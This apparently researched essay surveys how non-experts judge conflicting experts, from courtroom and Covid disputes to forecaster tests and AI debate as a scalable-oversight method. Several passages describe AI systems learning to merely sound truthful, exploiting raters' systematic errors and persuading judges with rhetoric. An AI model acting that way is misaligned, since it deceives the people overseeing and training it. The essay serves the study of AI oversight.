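# How reliably can non-experts judge which of two expert claims is correct?

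## The question and how accuracy is measured

A non-expert evaluator, or judge, is someone who must decide which claim is correct while knowing less about the subject than those making the claims. Examples include jurors when expert witnesses contradict each other, patients with two conflicting diagnoses, and the people AI companies pay to compare a chatbot's answers.

In 2004, two police laboratories disagreed about a fingerprint on a bag of detonators from the Madrid train bombings. The FBI matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. The Spanish police raised doubts early, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Ignored Spain's Doubt on Fingerprint*. The non-expert was Robert Jones, the US district judge whom prosecutors asked for warrants. He apparently did not know about the dispute, because sworn statements had led him to believe that the American and Spanish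 analysts agreed, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Report faults FBI in train bombings investigation*. Mayfield spent 14 days in custody. Then the Spanish police identified an Algerian man as the source of the print and the FBI withdrew its match, according to the Office of the Inspector General, the US Department of Justice's internal watchdog.

The usual advice to laypeople (look at reputation, get a second opinion) would not have helped Jones much. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General noted that the FBI laboratory called fingerprint identification the "gold standard for forensic science" and that many examiners claimed an error rate of zero. The court appointed its own expert, who made the same mistake, according to ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*.

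To measure how often laypeople go wrong, researchers need many disputes with known answers, because one notorious error doesn't show how common such errors are. They also need to be clear about what the judge lacks.

### Three expertise gaps

Most obviously, Jones lacked evidence. The Spanish doubts existed, but he did not see them. This *evidence gap* is also the easiest to create in a laboratory. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The judges saw the arguments and some short verified quotations. General knowledge was nearly useless, and in 91% of the debates the judge began by giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

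Disclosing the source text to the judge closes an evidence gap. Michael and colleagues point out that debaters with no time limit could end up quoting the whole story. A more capable judge is a poor substitute for disclosure, at least when the judges are AI models. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared three language models of differing strength as judges of whether a text was sound, with and without the source document. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on sound and faulty items, so guessing gives 0.5. All three models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

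A *knowledge gap* is different, because the judge may see everything and still lack the background to weigh it. In the American breast implant trials, the plaintiffs' experts testified that silicone causes autoimmune disease, and the defence's experts testified that women with implants had such disease no more often than a control group. Jury selection excluded anyone with special knowledge of epidemiology or autoimmune disease (LSU Law Center, *Evaluating Expert Witnesses*). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied a knowledge gap experimentally, using ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. No text was hidden, but the AI debaters knew more than the people they were addressing, many of whom started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

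Finally, there is a *reasoning gap*, where the judge has the material but cannot follow the steps from it to the conclusion. *Cognitive Science*, the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the everyday example of a model writing code for human raters who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers the extreme case of an AI system whose reasoning no human could follow even with full access to it. This is a conjecture about future systems, but it shows why publishing more information would not always help.

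Real disputes involve both an evidence gap and a knowledge gap. If Jones had received both laboratories' reports, he would have had the evidence but lacked the knowledge to evaluate it. Most experiments create mainly one of these gaps, so people who judge well when the right quotation settles the question may not do as well in a dispute about statistics.

### What a percentage means

Judge accuracy is the share of disputes in which the judge picks the correct side. When there are two sides and each is correct equally often, guessing averages 50%, so a judge who scores 60% is one fifth of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy.

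Chance is often the wrong comparison, though, because judges already hold beliefs that can help or mislead them. A careful study therefore also measures an unaided baseline, which is the judges' accuracy on the same questions before they hear any expert. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, human judges started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected by chance, and reached 57.6% after reading a debate. Their final accuracy was 7.6 points above chance but 16.3 points above their own baseline. When GPT-5.2 was the judge, in a version of the experiment that gave it no starting belief, its accuracy rose from about 85% to about 90%, a much smaller gain than the human judges made, though its final score was much higher.

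Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake. Someone who assesses one claim at a time can accept a false claim, which is a *false positive*, or reject a true one. If half the claims are true, a person who accepts every claim scores 50%, and so does a person who rejects every claim. If 80% are true, the person who accepts every claim scores 80% without any discernment. Psychologists separate discernment from trust by tracking two rates, the share of true claims a person accepts and the share of false claims they accept. Greater trust raises both rates, while greater discernment widens the gap between them.

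Research on fake news shows how ignoring this distinction can mislead. Over a million people have played *Bad News*, a browser game that teaches players to recognise misinformation by having them spread it, and early evaluations found that players trusted false headlines less afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis of those evaluations, which found that in all but two cases the game had made players more sceptical in general but no better at telling true headlines from false. One exception had used different headlines before and after the game without swapping the sets between participants, so the later headlines may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the sets in a study of 150 Indian participants and found no significant change in discernment or scepticism.

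When two experts flatly contradict each other, nobody can believe both, so blanket trust drops out of the score. Other leanings stay in. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates one side's speeches used a rhetorical device such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Verdicts moved by 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the device, whether or not that side was right. (The experimenters kept only debates in which the device had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric probably does less.)

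An average can hide such an effect completely. For example, a judge might score 60% on plain debates, about 69% when the correct side uses the device, and about 51% when the wrong side does. Over an equal mix of the last two, the judge still averages 60%.

The last measure is calibration, the match between how confident judges are and how often they are right. A calibrated judge who claims 90% certainty is right nine times in ten. To encourage this, Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that he or she had put on the correct answer:

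- An even split costs 1 point.
- A probability of 90% on one answer costs 0.15 points if that answer is right and 3.3 if it is wrong.
- At 99% a wrong answer costs 6.6 points.

Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting what they believe. The judges in that experiment were fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident near the top of the scale, where calibration matters most. A judge who is right in only 60% of disputes can still be very useful if she is nearly always right when she feels sure, because one can act on those verdicts and ignore the rest.

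### Judging against deferring

Suppose a layperson faces 100 disputes. In each, one expert has better credentials than the other, and the better-credentialed expert is right in 80. The layperson's own reading of the arguments picks the right side in 60. Suppose also that the two are independent, so that the layperson reads equally well whichever expert is right. Then the disputes divide like this:

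| | Better-credentialed expert right | Better-credentialed expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson's reading right | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Layperson's reading wrong | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A layperson who ignores the arguments and always sides with the expert who has better credentials gets 80 out of 100 judgments right, while one who carefully weighs the arguments gets 60, which is still better than chance.

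A layperson who defers to credentials except where the arguments point the other way is following their own reading of the arguments every time, so they are again right in 60 disputes. Their reading favours the less-credentialed expert in 44 disputes (32 plus 12) and is right in only 12 of them. To be worth following against the credentials, it would have to be right in more than 80% of all disputes, or the layperson would have to know which of the 44 cases to trust it in, which is where calibration is useful.

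Whether 60% accuracy is a good score depends on what the layperson has to go on besides the experts' arguments. If both sides have hired equally eminent witnesses, credentials don't help the layperson choose, and 60% may be the best score available. If the layperson would have scored 65% without hearing the experts, hearing them reduced accuracy. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's analysis of how laypeople might choose between experts therefore covers outward signs, such as track record and agreement among experts, as well as performance in argument.

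Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found something close to this example in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people two-answer questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Unaided, the participants got 55% right. After questioning a language model that they knew to be right most of the time, they got 71% right. The model's own direct answers were right 75% of the time, so the participants would have scored higher by copying them.

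However, a layperson who always defers to the better-credentialed expert catches none of that expert's 20 errors in the table, while one who relies on their own mediocre reading catches 12. Which policy is better depends on whether the aim is to be right as often as possible or to find out where the stronger party is wrong, which is what people who supervise AI systems need to do.

### Why AI developers came to need the answer

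Developers train AI assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare several responses to the same prompt. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to their choices, then trains the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The raters' judgment is the only check on whether responses are true. If raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, Michael and colleagues warn, the training produces models that merely sound truthful.

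A rater who picks the better answer in 60 of 100 comparisons supplies 40 wrong labels. Adding more raters averages out random mistakes but reinforces *systematic errors*, which are mistakes that raters share and repeat. The assistant can learn to exploit these systematic errors.

This mattered less while raters could check most of what a model wrote. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues now list five bottlenecks in human supervision, one of which is that supervisors can verify only what their expertise allows. Automatic checks, such as running a program against tests, leave raters with less to check, but Liu and colleagues note that an incomplete check can pass work that fails the intended task. Much work has no automatic check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research includes such work, and that when a task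 is vague and hard to supervise, a human's approval does not indicate that the work is correct.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not check unaided. AISI describes the general idea as reducing a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably.

Debate is one such method. Two equally capable experts, human or AI, argue for opposite answers, and a judge chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it for AI in 2018, hoping that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth, and the judge only needs to recognise a good refutation when an expert gives one.

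Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask questions. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of training on human feedback, with an expert who is deliberately dishonest in half of the sessions. This baseline is fairly easy to beat, because a judge who trusts every consultant scores exactly 50%. The same judge would have scored 75% with Recchia's language model, which gave its own answers. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

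*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) added a stricter comparison called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither side replies to the other. Any accuracy that debate adds beyond double consultancy comes from rebuttal. Experiments have since found that debate helps in some settings and not in others. Showing only that debate beats consultancy leaves open whether the judges would have done better by answering unaided or by deferring.

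## Philosophical arguments about what a layperson can know

A layperson who wants to defer to the better expert has to work out who that is. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) gave the standard form of this difficulty, the novice/2-experts problem. Two people who claim expertise contradict each other, and a novice must choose between them without the time or ability to become an expert. Goldman asks whether the novice can have good reason to trust one more than the other. How often novices choose correctly is a separate question, because a novice can be right by luck or wrong despite having good reasons.

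The philosopher John Hardwig argued that laypeople trust experts blindly, because they lack the experts' reasons. Others, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, held that people may believe what others tell them unless they have grounds for doubt. Goldman points out that this default does not help when two speakers contradict each other. The novice then needs evidence about the speakers, much as a juror hearing conflicting eyewitnesses can find out who was at the scene and how well each sees.

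He lists five sources of such evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

The early months of the Covid-19 pandemic are a hard test for all five. Neil Ferguson headed an infectious disease centre at Imperial College London, where modellers estimated that the virus would kill 40 million people worldwide if governments did nothing. John Ioannidis, one of the most cited medical researchers in the world, wanted more data before governments imposed costly restrictions. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* (Levy and Savulescu, 2020) uses these two men to illustrate a dispute between genuine experts, rather than between an expert and a crank.

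### Following an argument and noticing who argues better

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if only experts can tell whether it is true and *exoteric* if novices can tell too. The Covid dispute involved both kinds. It was partly about the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die. In early 2020 most countries were testing mainly people with symptoms. If 1,000 people test positive and 10 of them die, the rate looks like 1%, but if another 9,000 people were infected and never tested, it is 0.1%. Anyone can follow this arithmetic, so it is exoteric. The number of untested infections was esoteric, and at that stage the experts didn't know it either.

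Goldman says a novice has *direct* justification for believing an argument's conclusion if the novice sees that the premises are true and that they support the conclusion. He thinks such justification is hard to get from an expert's argument, since many of the premises are esoteric and the other expert disputes them.

He is more hopeful about *indirect* justification, in which the novice infers from how the debate goes which expert knows more. Suppose one expert rebuts all of her opponent's evidence, and he rebuts none of hers. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound. But the best explanation of the pattern may be that the first expert knows more, and the expert who knows more is more likely to be right.

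To reason this way, the novice has to know that the pattern comes from knowledge rather than debating skill. Goldman is wary of speed and polish because a well-coached witness can have both. Thomas Grundmann, in a chapter also called *Experts*, gives debate performance no substantial weight. A quack can do as well as an expert if novices simply count objections and replies, and novices would already need to be experts to count only the good objections and correct replies.

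Grundmann gives the example of a German talk show in January 2019 on which the lung specialist Dieter Köhler and the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann argued about whether nitrogen oxides harm people at around the legal limit. Köhler was quick and made the commonsense argument that smokers inhale vastly higher concentrations and don't die within months. Wichmann awkwardly cited numbers and studies. Köhler came across as slightly more convincing, but he had never done research on nitrogen oxides, and the overwhelming majority of the relevant scientists agreed with Wichmann. Finding out how often audiences go wrong like this takes experiments on the cues that people use.

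In the Covid dispute, even an apparently simple argument for caution could support either side. If the virus was very deadly and lockdowns worked, caution favoured lockdowns. Levy and Savulescu note that if the fatality rate was much lower and lockdowns were less effective, caution meant avoiding a devastating recession. A novice could fully understand both arguments and still have no way to choose between them.

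### Counting heads

Goldman argues that novices who can't judge the arguments can't always rely on the number of experts on each side. He says that a guru with a thousand slavish followers is no more credible than the guru alone, and that a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it.

He supports this with a proof from Bayes' rule. The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times likelier it is if the claim is true than if it is false. When an expert X asserts a claim and a second expert Y agrees, the strength of the combined evidence is:

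strength of X's assertion × (chance that Y agrees with X when X is right ÷ chance that Y agrees with X when X is wrong)

Suppose a novice is 50% confident in a claim before X asserts it, and X is right 80% of the time. X's assertion has a strength of 80 ÷ 20, or 4, which raises the novice's confidence to 80%. If Y is equally reliable and works independently, Y's agreement multiplies the strength by another 4, and the novice's confidence rises to 94%. If Y always agrees with X, or agrees 40% of the time whether or not X is right, Y's agreement has a strength of 1 and the novice's confidence stays at 80%. Y's agreement can still be useful if Y is only partly independent. If Y agrees with X in 90% of the cases where X is right and 60% of those where X is wrong, the novice's confidence rises to 86%.

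So the novice has to know that Y would have been less likely to agree if X had been wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can be true. Y may have run a separate experiment, or may have examined X's reasons, looked for objections and found that the objections failed. He thinks novices can often expect this of scientists, who criticise each other's work.

However, experts are rarely close to unanimous, and when they divide, the larger camp may have the weaker evidence. With the same 80% reliability, three independent experts who agree provide evidence of 64 to 1 for their view, while a leader with nine blind followers provides only 4 to 1 for the opposing view. A novice who started out undecided should then be about 94% confident that the three are right.

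Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he rejects Goldman's general principle that agreement adds no evidence when the experts did not form their views independently. He thinks the formal argument for the principle rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing.

A follower's opinion could count as evidence if the follower tends to choose good teachers. Suppose a teacher is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). A novice who hears only the teacher should believe a claim with 70% confidence. Suppose also that a student follows 80% of good teachers and 20% of useless ones. When the novice learns that the student follows this teacher, the chance that the teacher is good rises to 80%, and confidence in the claim rises to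 82%, even though the student never examined the claim. This fits Goldman's formula, because the student is more likely to agree with a teacher who is right, but it doesn't fit his picture of the follower as a mere clone. Students like this give evidence only about the teacher, so no number of them can raise the novice's confidence in the claim above 90%.

Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people decide one after another, and each can see what earlier people chose. After a few people have made the same choice, it can be sensible for the next person to ignore their own evidence and copy the others. Everyone is then behaving reasonably, but the later choices add almost no new evidence. Coady ends with a qualified defence of judging by how many experts take each side.

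Judging experts would be easier if novices could presume that experts form their views independently until they had evidence otherwise, as the philosopher John Pollock suggested. Goldman rejects this presumption because people in the same field often share teachers and influences. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, adds that scientists have to depend on each other. Co-authors often can't check each other's work, and a biologist may accept evolutionary theory partly on trust. The healthy amount of deference differs between fields, so a novice needs knowledge of climate science to assess climate sceptics' accusation that its scientists are engaged in groupthink.

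In early 2020 epidemiologists' predictions differed dramatically, so there was no consensus. Levy and Savulescu warned against trusting even an emerging majority, because rival groups had had little time to test each other's results with different methods. Governments had to act before the number of experts who held a view would have been good evidence for it.

### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A university grants a degree when its examiners are satisfied that the student has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. The degree is therefore only as reliable as the examiners' beliefs, and a school of astrology could certify its graduates by the same procedure.

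This leads to a regress. A novice who wants to rely on a doctorate must know that the university is competent. They could ask an accrediting body, but then they need to know that this body is competent, and so on. Levy sees this problem in third-party appraisals generally, because people who disagree about which expert to trust are unlikely to agree about who should assess the experts. Grundmann finds a similar circle in counting how many experts hold each view, since the novice must already know who the experts are.

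Even a sound institution certifies only a person's past competence, so their latest opinion may still be wrong. Grundmann cites Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. In the lockdown dispute, credentials did not help laypeople choose between the two men because both had outstanding ones.

Information about interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Goldman says that if only one of two experts has a financial stake, and the novice knows nothing else about them, it is reasonable to favour the other. But the cancer figures don't show how much of the gap was due to bias, since companies may have sponsored studies of more promising drugs.

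To use this test, a novice must know who has a stake and how strongly it affects their judgement, which is difficult when both sides have one. Levy notes that climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of chasing grants and prestige, and that scientists do respond to such incentives, as psychology's many unreplicable findings suggest. He believes the fossil fuel industry's money is a much stronger source of bias, but argues that a novice who is seriously unsure can't establish this. Tobacco companies made bias even harder to recognise by funding genuine research into rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. A bias that an entire field shares is worse, because the other experts a novice might consult have it too.

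### Track records

Goldman thinks experts' track records may be a novice's best evidence about which expert to trust. But novices who can't judge answers in the expert's field may be unable to tell how many the expert got right.

His solution is that an esoteric statement can become exoteric. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe can look up and check. Similarly, a car owner who can't fix an engine can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. A person who keeps getting such answers right, when many wrong answers were possible, probably knows something that the novice doesn't.

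Track records can also end the regress of credentials. Once novices have verified a few experts directly, they have some reason to trust the people those experts trained or recommend. Much of Goldman's cautious optimism therefore depends on novices being able to check at least some records.

Laypeople often can't check an expert's track record. Goldman concedes that a juror has no opportunity to research the witnesses' past performance. Grundmann adds that fields such as history and philosophy make few predictions, and that many scientific predictions come true only in laboratories, where laypeople couldn't interpret the result. A good record may also be irrelevant to the claim in question. Levy points out that if new brake pads work well, this shows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

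The estimate of 40 million Covid deaths also couldn't be compared with the outcome, because it described what would happen without any interventions, and governments did intervene. The harm done by lockdowns is hard to check too. Levy compares it to the harm done by the 2008 recession. Researchers have linked that recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries, but there is also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. If experts still dispute what happened, a novice can't use the outcome to score their forecasts.

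Mathematicians have separately studied whether formal tests of forecasters can detect someone who only pretends to know. In *Track Records*, Alice Huang asks what happens when everyone can see everyone else's record and the records contain no mistakes. In her simulation, scientists estimate which of six possible values is the probability that a biased coin lands heads. In each round they toss the coin once and update their beliefs, some with more error than others. They then combine their updated beliefs with the average opinion of the colleagues who have best predicted past tosses. In a comparison version, they rank each other in the same way but form their beliefs alone.

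In Huang's simulations, listening to the best predictors lowered the group's average accuracy and made a scientist's standing among colleagues a much weaker sign of accuracy. Early on, some scientists have good records by luck, and the others move towards their opinions. Soon everybody believes nearly the same thing, and it becomes very hard to tell from the records who is more accurate. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% is better than one who says 72%, but it would take roughly 8,400 tosses for the expected difference between their scores to reach two standard errors. Huang's main simulations ran for 100 tosses.

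Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until the 51st round before listening to anyone, and improved less when half of them chose their sources at random. Huang notes that a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman had more favorable results, partly because its scientists learned slowly whom to consult and so were less likely to settle on an early mistake. Track records can therefore help, but a group that acts on short ones can spoil the evidence it needs to correct itself.

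Huang's model includes no complete novices, so it doesn't measure how well laypeople use track records. It is more relevant to laypeople who rely on scientists' opinions of each other. Coady has argued elsewhere that experts who work closely together can usually recognise other experts. In Huang's simulation they often couldn't, even with perfect information about past predictions.

### Does choosing well take expertise?

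The legal scholar Scott Brewer, in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles has proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Twelve non-mathematicians listen to both groups and then decide which is right. Brewer thinks American courts do something disturbingly close to this. Jurors who don't understand the aims and methods of science choose between scientific witnesses by credentials, reputation and demeanour. He calls such choices "epistemically arbitrary" and concludes that verdicts based on them are often unjustified.

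Calling the juror's choice "arbitrary" is too strong if that means no better than guessing, since deferring to credentials can beat guessing even when the juror doesn't understand why. But Brewer is concerned with justification, and a juror who doesn't know how often the better-credentialed expert is right can't use that expert's accuracy to justify the choice. His argument therefore undermines a juror's claim to have chosen rationally more than it shows that jurors choose badly.

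Levy is sceptical too, though he accepts that Goldman's criteria are good and that people already use them. He argues that using them well in a persisting dispute takes expertise. He compares novices who attempt it to experts who make claims in fields outside their own, which philosophers call *epistemic trespassing*. If a virologist's opinion on the economic costs of lockdown is unreliable, a novice's judgement about which economist has the better record is unlikely to be more reliable.

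Levy thinks people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust the experts those universities employ, while someone who trusts other institutions will check credentials just as conscientiously and end up believing different people. For instance, telling opponents of Covid vaccines to check credentials would not have helped, because they already had and could point to Robert Malone, a scientist who describes himself as the inventor of mRNA technology.

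Anderson (2011) is much more hopeful in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*. She argues that citizens who can't assess research directly can still assess the people who do it. She ranks people with doctorates above those with master's degrees, active researchers above other doctorate holders, and winners of major grants and awards higher still. She says laypeople should also look for signs of dishonesty, such as cherry-picking evidence or evading peer review, and then see whether the trustworthy experts agree. Using global warming as her test case, she claims that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web can do this easily.

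She acknowledges that public opinion on warming nonetheless differs from the scientific consensus. As Levy reads her, she thinks the criteria work but something discourages people from using them, so she recommends more dialogue between political camps and exposure to a wider range of information. Levy thinks many people do use the criteria but start from misplaced trust. He would rather change what they encounter, for example by giving more reliable news sources a wider reach.

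Levy's argument applies to disputes that persist, so it covers less ground than it first seems to. He says that where a track record is easy to read, people have usually already read it and stopped arguing. The criteria may therefore settle many questions that nobody thinks of as disputes. Anderson's method should also work for people who already trust universities and scientific journals. Grundmann similarly recommends accepting working scientists as experts unless there are signs that their field has gone wrong, then following the consensus among them. He says a quick look at Wikipedia would have been enough for the talk show's viewers.

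Experts had a consensus on some disputed questions during the pandemic but not on others. Vaccines in general had decades of testing and a strong consensus behind them, and Levy and Savulescu said that laypeople should defer to it. On lockdowns, Anderson's ranking produced a tie, and there was no consensus to break it. It wasn't clear which experts to count, since assessing the harms of lockdowns required economists and mental health researchers as well as epidemiologists. A compromise between disagreeing experts isn't always safe either. If one doctor prescribes antibiotics and another advises against them, both may agree that half a dose is the worst choice.

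Levy and Savulescu tentatively advised governments to follow their established scientific advisers, as the least bad option. They accepted that this could lead different countries to different policies. Sweden and the UK were already relying on models with very different predictions, so a Swede and a Briton who each trusted their own government's advisers would have reached opposite conclusions about the same virus.

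## Mathematical models of choosing between informed parties

Economists and computer scientists have asked under what conditions a judge who knows nothing about a subject could pick the right expert nearly every time. Disputes between forecasters are the easiest to analyse because the judge eventually sees what happened.

### Testing forecasters

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain every day, and a judge who knows no meteorology wants to find out whether the forecaster knows any. An obvious test is calibration, which means checking whether it rained on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster said 70%.

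An ignorant forecaster can pass this test whatever the weather does. He uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and records how often it rains after each. If one of these records already matches its forecast, he uses that forecast. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring forecasts, say 60% and 70%, where it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one, because it can't rain less often than 0% or more often than 100% of the time. He chooses between these two at random. If it rains, the record for 70% improves if he chose 70%, and the record for 60% gets worse if he chose 60%. Dry weather has the opposite effect. With the right odds, the expected gains and losses nearly cancel, and in the long run he looks calibrated to within about one step of his scale.

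A cleverer test doesn't help distinguish experts from people who know nothing. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* lists nine papers from 1998 to 2009 with versions of the same result: if an expert who knows the true probabilities and reports them honestly can pass a test, someone who knows nothing can also pass it by choosing forecasts strategically.

A test of a single forecaster can pass someone who lacks relevant information. Suppose that each morning someone secretly picks one of two coins at random and tosses it. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. A forecaster who can't see which coin it is says 50% every day, and over many days heads comes up half the time. A test that uses only his forecasts and the results can't fail him without also failing an expert who truthfully described a fair coin, because their records would be the same. Al-Najjar and Weinstein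 (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, trace this paradox to the way a lottery over probabilities reduces to a single probability when there is only one expert.

Now add a second forecaster who can see the coin. She says 90% on some mornings and 10% on others, and her forecasts fit the results much better than his do. The judge can measure this by comparing the probabilities that the two of them gave to what actually happened. On a morning when the true probability of heads is 90%:

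- Heads multiplies the odds that she is the informed one by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8.
- Tails multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2.

The natural logarithm of the odds rises by an average of 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats, per round. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to 4.6 nats, so reaching them takes about 13 rounds. The same holds on mornings when the true probability is 10%.

Thirteen rounds is only an average. After 13 rounds, there is about a 62% chance that the odds in favour of the informed forecaster are 100 to 1 or better, since two surprises leave them well below that. But the chance that the odds ever reach 100 to 1 in favour of the ignorant forecaster is at most 1%, however many rounds there are.

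Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that a simple test based on reputation can always identify which of two experts is informed. The judge doesn't need to know anything about the true probabilities in advance, and can reach any desired level of precision within a fixed time. This is a stronger guarantee than Goldman offers for track records. The test takes much longer when the two forecasts are close together, but choosing the wrong forecaster then does little harm.

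Comparing two forecasters will put one ahead even if both are ignorant. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a test that can fail both. It checks whether each expert is calibrated given what the others predicted. Suppose a coin is flipped every morning and one forecaster always gives heads a 50% chance. He may be calibrated over all mornings, but if heads comes up 90% of the time when his rival says 90%, he is not calibrated given his rival's forecasts. A true expert is guaranteed to pass whatever the others do, and false experts fail except on a set of processes that is small in a technical sense.

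Stewart shows that a judge can generally test a single forecaster too, if she starts with beliefs about how the events arise and accepts a small chance of failing a true expert.

*On comparison of expert* (2017) notes that people constantly face conflicting forecasts in weather, finance and medicine, yet research on testing experts had almost entirely ignored comparisons between them. But comparison requires a series of forecasts from both experts with known outcomes, which the jurors in the breast implant trials did not have.

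### Opposed parties and verifiable evidence

When no outcome will show which expert is right, the judge has to rely on what the experts choose to tell her. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed this problem in 1986, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. In their model, the parties know the facts and care about the judge's decision. They can leave things out, but they can't lie, because the judge can verify whatever they disclose.

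Suppose a manufacturer has ten safety studies of a product, and the judge should approve it if at least six found no harm. Only four did, and the manufacturer discloses only those four. A naive judge sees four favourable studies and no unfavourable ones, and approves the product. A sceptical judge who knows there are ten studies assumes the missing six are unfavourable, and refuses. If seven had been favourable, the manufacturer would have shown her enough of them to win approval. A sceptical judge like this can therefore reach the right decision with only one interested party.

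But the judge has to know how many studies exist and what the manufacturer wants. If she knows neither, competition between the parties can still inform her. Suppose a consumer group that opposes the product has the same ten studies. It will disclose the six that found harm, the manufacturer will disclose the other four, and even a judge who takes everything at face value will see all ten. Milgrom and Roberts found that this works when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. This means that whenever the judge is about to decide wrongly, at least one party must want the right decision and have a fact that would lead her to it. Competition between two manufacturers who both want approval wouldn't help, because both would hide the same six studies.

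The result assumes that the judge can verify what she hears, so it applies mostly when she lacks evidence, rather than the expertise to assess it. A juror can confirm that a study of breast implants exists and what it concluded, but she may not know whether its control group was suitable. If the experts disagree about that, she can't check either claim.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) designed a form of debate for claims that the judge cannot check directly. The experts break the disputed claim into smaller ones until they reach one that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues say that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie is an empirical question in each setting.

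"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. They follow one line of argument, each making the strongest point available at every turn, instead of listing everything relevant, such as beaches and temperatures. This keeps the debate short, however many arguments there are in total.

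To see how much a judge could learn this way, Irving and colleagues replaced her with a fast computer program, meaning one whose running time grows only as a power of the length of the question. Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory they take to solve, and the set of problems that such a judge can settle grows with the number of turns the experts get:

- A judge who works alone can settle only what she can compute quickly. This class of problems is P.
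- If Alice may offer a solution for the judge to check, the class is NP. For example, nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of a 600-digit number, but anyone can multiply two proposed factors and see whether they are right.
- If Bob may reply, Alice wins only if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. This is a step above NP.
- If the number of turns may grow with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomically long time. Mathematicians believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

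Counting prime numbers shows how the extra turns help. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499. Bob disputes this, so she has to say how many are in each half of the range. The two figures must add up to her total, so at least one is false. Bob points to a false one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After at most 20 splits, one number is left, and Alice has made a false claim about whether it is prime. The judge has done a few additions and checked one number instead of a million. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob could not have won, so truth is her best strategy.

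Goldman's novice infers which of two experts knows more from the pattern of their argument, whereas the judge in this debate checks the last step herself. She still has to infer everything else, because the single line of argument she saw is evidence about the others only if both debaters chose their moves well. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) generalizes the comparison, so that any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss can count as a debate about who wins it.

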